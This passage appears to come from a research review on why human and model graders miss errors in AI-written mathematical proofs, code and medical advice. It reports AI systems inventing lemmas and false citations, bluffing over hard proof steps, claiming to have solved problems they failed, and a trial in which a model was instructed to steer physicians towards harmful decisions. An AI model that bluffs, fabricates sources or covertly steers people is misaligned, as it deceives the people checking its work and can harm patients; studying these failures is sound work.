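Finally, a model may invent a theorem. In another problem, n people share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person, and the task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets at least 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro based its whole proof on an invented "Fair Partition Lemma" and gave references for it, including a paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma restates the problem but drops the condition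 that the cupcakes in a group be neighbours, and without that condition the claim can fail when there are three people.

### How model judges scored the 2025 olympiad proofs

Petrov and colleagues had 11 models attempt each of the six problems four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the answers, with two experts per problem. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the 11 scored 2.0 or less. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, with the notable exceptions of two attempts by o3. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded, so a grader used to reading their work might give such claims too much weight.

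The researchers also had three models grade the answers. Each received the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

| Evaluator | Average for the four best models | Average for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

*Scores out of 42, calculated from the results for each model in Petrov and colleagues. The experts' scores determine which models count as the four best.*

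The largest inflation was about 22-fold, when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points and the experts gave them 0.9. The ratio is this large partly because the expert score is so small, so the averages are more informative. They show that o3-mini graded too generously and hardly distinguished the better models from the worse ones. Subtracting a fixed number of points from its scores would correct only the first problem.

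The researchers suspect that presentation influenced o3-mini's grades. They suggest that it marked Flash-Thinking down for disorderly answers and gave QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, its highest score (23.8, against 1.2 from the experts) because QwQ's attempts were simpler. But they also describe QwQ's answers as chaotic, which makes this explanation doubtful.

### How often do expert graders miss an error?

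*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected expert verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. They judged about 43% of the proofs correct. In more than 1,700 wrong solutions that the researchers analysed, the models admitted failure only 114 times, and o3 made 109 of those admissions.

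Two graders independently judged about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

The researchers used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Suppose that each grader gives the wrong verdict with probability p, and that one grader's mistakes are independent of the other's. The two agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p²:

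0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0

p = (1 − √0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.05

The equation also has a solution near 95%, which would mean that the graders were nearly always wrong.

The estimate of 5% depends on independence, and a well-hidden gap is likely to escape both graders. Let b be the share of proofs on which both give the wrong verdict. When two people disagree about whether a proof is correct, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 9.6% of disagreements add half of 9.6% to the average error rate:

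p = 4.8% + b

If the two graders make errors independently, the share of proofs they both misjudge is the square of their error rate, or about 0.3%, which gives the researchers' estimate of 5%. If both misjudged the same 5% of proofs, their average error rate would be 9.8%, and if they both misjudged the same 10%, it would be 14.8%. They would agree 90.4% of the time in all three cases, so 5% is close to the lowest error rate that fits the data.

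These mistakes may also fall mostly on one kind of proof. If every mistake was a wrong proof that a grader accepted, the wrong proofs would be the 57% labelled incorrect plus the ones accepted by mistake. The false positive rate would then be about 8% (5 out of 62) if the graders' mistakes were independent, and roughly 15% (10 out of 67) if both graders missed the error in 5% of all the proofs.

Graders might have missed the same errors because they worked from the same guidelines and, where available, the same official solution. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a summary by o4-mini that listed possible problems with each proof. Graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, but a summary that missed an error could have reassured both graders. How often graders agreed with o4-mini did not change significantly after the summaries were introduced,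 so they probably didn't simply follow the model, though it may still have influenced them somewhat. Graders could also decline to judge proofs they found too convoluted, so the estimate leaves out some of the hardest cases. Researchers could measure b directly by including proofs with known errors without telling the graders.

### Model judges that agree with experts

On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. Experts agreed with each other about as often. Possible causes of the improvement over the olympiad results include newer models, clearer prompts and an easier task, since the judges only had to call a proof correct or incorrect.

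Only 36% of the test proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% accurate on the others'. A model that checks its own work may therefore miss a gap that another model would find.

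GPT-5 scored 89.0% when given a correct solution, no better than without one. A reference can show whether a short factual answer is correct, as it did for the human graders in EMBER. But a correct proof shows only that the result is true, and a different proof of the same result may still contain an invalid step.

A reference proof can even cause grading mistakes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a model judge that compared AI proofs with published ones and flagged 29 errors. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three cases, the judge had faulted a proof for leaving out cubes because the published proof covered them, but the statement to be proved concerned only squares. The experts saw the judge's analysis before deciding, which may have influenced them, and checking flagged errors reveals little about how many the judge missed.

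In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found that newer models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. The researchers therefore compared two models' proofs for qualities such as brevity and simplicity only when both had passed a correctness check.

### Research problems and paid referees

Olympiad problems have known solutions that graders can study in advance. Research-level proofs are longer, and only a few people may know the field well enough to check them. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems whose human solutions are unpublished. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet.

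*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers recruited 30 specialists as referees and gave them modest research funding in return. The referees met for two days in June and graded 39 solutions to ten problems, with two or three referees reading each solution and none knowing which system had written it. The organisers passed 17 solutions as flawless or needing only minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

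Referees repeatedly found that the solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. One solution to a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence, was lucid. It covered easy material at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works. If that paragraph filled a tenth of a page in a ten-page proof, a grader reading at an even pace would spend 1% of their time on it.

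Other bluffs used false citations. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader who didn't know the paper would have had to look it up. On a probability problem, the same system attributed two key lemmas to sources that don't contain them. One of the lemmas was at least as strong as a conjecture that was still open at the time.

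The most subtle error involved a single condition. A problem about random processes required a property to hold at every starting point, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that guarantees it only at "almost every" point, which allows exceptions with zero probability. Its solution described this property as the key point. The organisers judged that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

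A bluffed step can also be true. In another matroid solution, the system claimed a fact it needed was in the literature. It wasn't, but the referees thought it was probably correct and spent a lot of time working out how to prove it. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's view that generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output" rather than the quality that appearance is supposed to indicate. The uneven detail fits that view, but it also has a simpler explanation. The system has many published examples to follow for the routine steps and can't do the hard one.

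The second round shows that specialists can catch subtle bluffs, but not how many they miss. The referees' verdicts are the gold labels, so a gap that both referees overlook goes unrecorded. First Proof and the two earlier studies also did not test the wording of a bluff separately. That would require giving graders two versions of the same incomplete proof, with the missing step described as "clear" in one and as unproved in the other.

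### When a system can decline to answer

The systems had improved a lot by the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that makes several AI models check one another's work, solved nine of ten new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition, so a badly written proof from a current system may well be correct.

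This round also introduced negative scores for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with zero for no submission. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability q of being right can expect:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

It should therefore submit an answer only if q is above 50%. Without the penalty, a bluff could gain points and never lose any. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the problems and got three of the other five right. Even with the penalty, the only system built on an open-weight model (one whose internals anyone can download) submitted answers that all contained major errors.

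### Hundreds of proofs at once

Thirty specialists can grade a few dozen solutions in two days, but AI systems can now produce far more. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error is an ordinary slip that need not involve bluffing, but it can invalidate a proof just as completely. If a term is added when it should be subtracted, an inequality that the proof relies on may no longer hold.

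Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they say is normal in research mathematics. Neither number is an error rate, because nobody had checked all the manuscripts by then.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check, so a human grader doesn't have to check each step of those proofs.

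### What formal checking removes

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms, earlier steps or theorems it has already checked. Confident wording and a clear layout do not affect the result.

This rules out each kind of bluffed step. Lean requires a proof even of a step the author calls trivial, although its automatic procedures can often supply one if the step really is easy. Checking 40 cases proves only those 40 cases. An assumption has to be stated and justified before the proof can use it. In the false proof that 2 = 1, Lean would require a proof that a − b is not zero, and none exists. The author would also have to prove an invented theorem before using it. Lean lets authors mark a gap and carry on, or add their own axioms, but it can list both, so a reader can check for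 them quickly.

### What formal checking leaves to the reader

Lean confirms that the formal statement has been proved, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches what the author meant. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it returns zero if the true answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. Someone who overlooks this may formalize a different claim from the one they intended. A condition that nothing can satisfy is a worse mistake. Any claim is true of every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers, so a theorem with that condition is easy to prove but applies to nothing.

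Expert reviewers miss errors of this kind too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into formal statements and then reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra later audited the translations and found mistakes in 11, which people confirmed and corrected. Seven other theorems were false as published because they left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't match their authors' intended meaning.

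People wrote these short statements specifically to be accurate. The rate could be higher or lower when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A grader checking one of those results could skip the proof, but would still need to know the field well enough to compare the formal and original statements and every definition they use.

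## Why are errors in hard-to-read code missed?

Few programs come with a formal proof, so a grader usually has to judge code by reading it, running it, or both. A grader who reads the code follows its logic and checks that it does what the task requires. To test it, the grader chooses inputs, works out the right outputs and compares them with what the program returns. Each test covers only the input that the grader tried, while reading can cover many inputs at once. For example, someone who sees that a program divides by the length of a list knows that it will fail whenever the list is empty.

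Code that is hard to follow takes longer to read, so a grader with little time relies more on tests, as with the less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that a bug affects a share s of possible inputs and the grader tries t of them at random. The chance that every test passes is:

(1 − s)ᵗ

If the bug affects 10% of inputs, three tests will miss it 73% of the time, and the grader would need 29 tests to bring this below 5%.

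Graders can do better than chance by trying inputs likely to cause errors, but reading the code helps them choose those inputs. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged short pieces of code. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided the code was wrong, they had worked through a failing example. In 14 of those 18, they used the example to confirm a suspicion they already had. A grader who can't follow the code may never form the suspicion that leads to the right test.

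### Counting the paths through a program

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures how much a program branches. To calculate it, draw the program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that always runs as a unit, and each edge is an arrow to a block that may run next. With E edges, N nodes and P separate routines, the complexity is:

M = E − N + 2P

For a single routine, M is also the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, plus one. McCabe recommended splitting up any routine with an M above 10.

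Suppose that a ticket costs €10, or €5 for anyone aged 65 or over, and a program must work out the total for two people. One version uses a helper function:

```
def fare(age):
    if age > 65:
        return 5
    return 10

def total(a, b):
    return fare(a) + fare(b)
```

Another version uses nested branches:

```
def total(a, b):
    if a > 65:
        if b > 65:
            return 10
        return 15
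    if b > 65:
        return 15
    return 20
```

Both versions have the same bug. They give the discount to people over 65 instead of people aged 65 or over, so a 65-year-old pays full price.

The nested version has three "if" statements, four "return" lines and an exit, which makes eight nodes. Two arrows leave each "if" and one leaves each "return", which makes ten edges. M is therefore 10 − 8 + 2 = 4, or three decision points plus one. In the helper version, `fare` has an M of 2 and `total` has an M of 1, which sum to 3. The gap grows quickly with more people. For three people, the nested version needs seven "if" statements and has an M of 8, while the helper version stays at 3.

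A grader reading the helper version has only one line to check against the rule about age. In the nested version, the grader has to check the same comparison in three places, as well as each total. Testing doesn't easily make up for this. The age pairs 30 and 40, 70 and 30, 30 and 70, and 70 and 80 cover all four paths through the nested version, and it gets every answer right, because only a 65-year-old exposes the bug. With ages chosen at random from 0 to 99, three tests would miss it 94% of the time, although a careful tester would try 65 on purpose because the rule mentions it.

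M measures only branching. Renaming `fare` to `f2` and `age` to `x`, or adding a comment that describes a different rule, would make the helper version harder to read without changing its M. A hundred lines of intricate arithmetic with no branches have an M of 1.

### Confusing patterns and names

Even one line of code can confuse readers. According to *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), Gopstein and colleagues introduced the term "atoms of confusion" for short, valid pieces of code that people often misread. For example, if `y` is 3 in C or Java, `x = y++` sets `x` to 3 and raises `y` to 4 because the `++` comes after `y`, but a reader may think that `x` becomes 4 as well. Later researchers found such patterns in the Linux kernel and linked them to bug-prone Java code.

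*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) compared snippets containing these patterns with equivalent snippets that avoided them. For 7 of the 14 patterns, people were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes when the pattern was present. The paper also cites an experiment with 73 students in which similar patterns in C significantly increased misunderstanding. These results show that the way code is written can by itself make people misread what the code does, but a grader checking a whole program may get other clues that something is wrong.

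Variable names and nesting affect how quickly people read code. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found in 2019 that code with shorter variable names takes longer to understand. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues in which people spent less time looking at code that followed a rule to minimise nesting. The code's correctness did not affect total review time. Slower reading should lead to more missed errors when time is short, but a grader with enough time might find as many errors as in easier code.

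### Does complexity predict missed errors?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the revision as written by a person or by an AI system had no clear effect. We would also need the acceptance rate for correct revisions to tell whether complexity hid the errors or just made developers more willing to accept any revision.

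The main experiment by Kaufman and colleagues measured both rates, but for a different comparison. In it, 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fitted functions that they could assume were correct. Assertions are lines of code that specify what must be true of a function's output. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their judgments were right or wrong.

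One function returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1. An incorrect assertion required the output to include every repeat from the first list, so it would have failed on that output. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

Incorrect assertions had a slightly higher average cyclomatic complexity than correct ones (4.85 against 4.28), but this did not explain why programmers judged them less accurately. The result doesn't rule out an effect of complexity, because such a small difference could hardly have explained a 25-point gap in accuracy. The type of logic seemed to matter more. Programmers were more accurate on assertions that checked a type or an arithmetic equality, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that assertions were easier to judge when each part matched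 a part of the function's description.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that people in real projects accepted or rejected without discussion. About 37% of the changes raised cyclomatic complexity and 3% lowered it, but this did not affect whether a project accepted them. Without gold labels marking which changes had bugs, these decisions can't show whether reviewers missed more bugs in the changes that raised complexity.

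People's ratings of readability are an imperfect measure too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code. They labelled the code as written by a junior or a very senior engineer, with or without AI. Engineers rated identical code as slightly less readable, less secure and lower in quality when the label named a junior author. The AI label had no detectable effect. Neither label changed how many comments the engineers left, so the bias may have affected their ratings more than their search for bugs.

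### When wrong code reads well

Readable code makes an error easier to find, but it can also give a grader less reason to look for one. In the ticket example, a comment saying "half price from age 65" would make the helper version look more trustworthy. A grader who read the comment and skimmed the code would miss the bug.

Kaufman and colleagues tested comments of this kind. Some described the assertion exactly, while others left out one of its conditions, such as saying that the output was sorted but not that it had no repeats. Exact comments did not make programmers more accurate than having no comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% without a comment, a difference that could be due to chance, but it was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Incomplete comments significantly raised programmers' confidence, from 3.99 without a comment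 to 4.25 out of 5, without improving their accuracy.

Simple code can also be unsafe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code from human developers with code from three AI models and found that the AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A missing security check adds no branches or confusing lines, so neither M nor a quick reading will reveal it.

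Clear code also doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what it should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a very small test in which Claude reviewed Python functions that each contained one planted bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted, overlooked the method and declared the function correct. Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the functions, depending on how obscure the relevant convention was.

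Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts this result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which assistance led to only 10% more security bugs. The size of the security problem was therefore uncertain even for the early assistants used in both experiments. The participants also wrote code rather than grading it. Perry and colleagues didn't vary how the code looked, so its neat appearance is only one possible reason for the participants' confidence.

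### Model judges and changes that do nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether model judges react to changes that don't affect what a program does. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from beginners' contests, each with one correct and one incorrect program written by people. They removed the original comments, then added a comment, renamed the variables or inserted an unused function. The judges saw the task and the program, but no tests or reference solution.

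| Change to the program | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 | −0.34 |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 | −0.70 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 1.29 | −0.37 |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 | −0.50 |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 | −0.16 |
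| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 | +0.33 |

*GPT-4o's verdicts on Python programs, from Moon and colleagues, with d′ and c calculated from them.*

The changes mostly affected how readily GPT-4o accepted programs. The differences in d′, which measures how well it told right programs from wrong ones, are small enough to be due to chance. Labelling a program "correct code" led GPT-4o to accept a third more of the wrong programs, and also more of the right ones. The label affected the other judges too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of wrong Python programs rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, and its acceptance of right ones from 64.2% to 82.8%.

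The effect of random names is surprising, because they should make a program harder to follow. Moon and colleagues found that random one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Adding more unused functions also strengthened their effect. Eight of them made the programs about six times as long and raised acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Acceptance of right programs also rose, from 79.7% to 89.3%, so d′ stayed at about 1.2. The added leniency may reflect the familiar preference for longer answers rather than a response to apparent complexity.

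When the researchers told Gemini to write test cases before judging, the changes had about half as much effect on its verdicts about wrong programs. But its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and changed the surrounding instructions to favour one of two programs. Judges became more accurate when the instructions favoured the right program and less accurate when they favoured the wrong one.

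Newer judges can catch nearly every error if they are strict enough, but they then reject a lot of sound code too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested several models on data-analysis code. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached it, but also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. The test did not vary how the code was presented, so names and comments could still affect a current judge.

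### How people review AI-written code at work

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which others can review before merging them into the project. Many pull requests from AI agents get little attention. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some fast merges are automatic, and a small change may need only a glance.

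*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review, and 59% of the reviewed ones had reviews only from AI. The lack of review may reflect the projects that use agents rather than the agents themselves. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's.

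*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

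Individual reviewers may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell. The paper attributes the reviewers' changed behavior to habituation, though they may also have learned which changes they could safely approve.

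These records do not show how many defects reviewers missed. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they read Python code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the code labelled as AI-written but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not score whether anyone found them.

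Presentation may also influence whether pull requests are accepted. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that acceptance was more closely linked to how a pull request was framed, while review effort was more closely linked to the size and spread of the code changes. A well-framed pull request may also be a better one, so the link doesn't show that framing misled anyone.

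Reviewers say they want to rely on reading. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 55.2% said their own reasoning through critical cases was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also put less weight on test coverage for AI-written code than for human-written code. But the amount of code to read is growing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found almost no difference in size between agents' and people's pull requests, so the extra work comes from the total volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines.

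## Do expertise, time and incentives protect graders?

Specialists miss errors in proofs and programs, but "expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, and each should catch different mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) illustrates this with a case from a trial of physicians. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The researchers had planted an error in the AI's answer, which suggested ALS instead and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never been given.

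General education might lead a grader to ask for evidence, but the answer offers some. Domain knowledge might even make the answer more plausible, since a physician knows that both diseases cause weakness and trouble swallowing. A grader who knows that these antibodies are strong evidence for myasthenia gravis can reject the answer immediately. Someone with practice in grading AI output might not know this, but might look for the muscle test in the case notes and find it missing.

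Expertise might make graders rely less on all surface features, because someone who can check the content has less need to judge by presentation. Or it might reduce their reliance on only some features. In a specialist's daily work, correct terminology and a familiar form of argument are useful signs of competence, because people without training rarely produce them. But language models produce them in both right and wrong answers, so a specialist who still relies on them could be misled.

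The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations can't distinguish between these possibilities. Neuroscientists and people with mathematical training were not impressed, but the added material was empty, and they could see that. A better test is an answer that uses the right terms and a standard argument to reach a wrong conclusion.

### Lay readers and medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested people without medical training. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

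One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about the condition has little basis for choosing between the two answers.

Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The first two figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and a response bias (c) of about −1.4, so participants could tell the two kinds of AI answer apart a little but accepted most of both. The 87% is not a false positive rate, because some low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than wrong. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes".

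The doctors' answers may have scored lowest because they were harder to read. Participants rated their understanding of them at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 4.58 for the high-accuracy ones. The doctors wrote in a clipped style with typing errors, but their answers also differed in content, so readability may not explain the lower scores.

A newer study, *But it sounded confident*, found lay readers more discerning. Participants read accurate and inaccurate medical advice that a chatbot gave in a confident or tentative tone. Inaccuracy lowered trust more than any other factor in the study, and tone had little effect. Participants often, but not always, recognised inaccurate advice. Those who reported low health literacy trusted the chatbot slightly more overall, but that doesn't show they were worse at telling good advice from bad.

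### Physicians given wrong advice

The case of the woman with drooping eyelids comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All six recommendations were sound for half of the physicians, but three contained deliberate errors for the other half.

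Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). With flawed recommendations, the share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole 14.4-point drop in top diagnoses came from the other three, where physicians would have been right only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice.

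The trial compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that right advice gave. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, measured unaided performance. In 2023, 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their own unaided level when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

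The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the AI argued for its errors in conversation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions). Each physician made diagnostic and treatment decisions with the same model under two conditions. Without telling the physicians, the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards the correct option in one condition and towards a harmful option in the other.

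| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

*Results over 2,485 decisions that the model tried to influence, from Barrit and colleagues.*

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two of the 225 reported suspecting systematic steering. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. But everyone in the experiment specialised in the field, so the results can't show whether people without that training would have done worse. A model that adapts its case to each person is also harder to resist than a fixed written answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's manner from the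 effect of its choice of facts.

### What still persuades specialists

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. They first answered alone. Then they saw an answer from an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

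The system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But how they responded to the system's advice depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
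| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

*From Chanda and colleagues.*

When the citations seemed irrelevant, the physicians almost never gave up a right answer. They did better than participants in the experiments on lay people's trust in citations, few of whom looked at the sources, but here the researchers required everyone to assess them. Most physicians switched to a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

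The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, and there were only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI wrong. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have been readier to see support in the source. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have come from harder questions, where the physician's first answer was little more than a guess.

An experiment on chest X-rays supports the same conclusion. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 images with help from an AI system, which sometimes explained its advice in words, pictures or both. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the system when its advice was wrong. Such a mismatch can occur if, for example, the explanation accurately describes a shadow on the lung but the system draws the wrong conclusion from it. People also did worse when the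 system was right but its explanation contained many errors.

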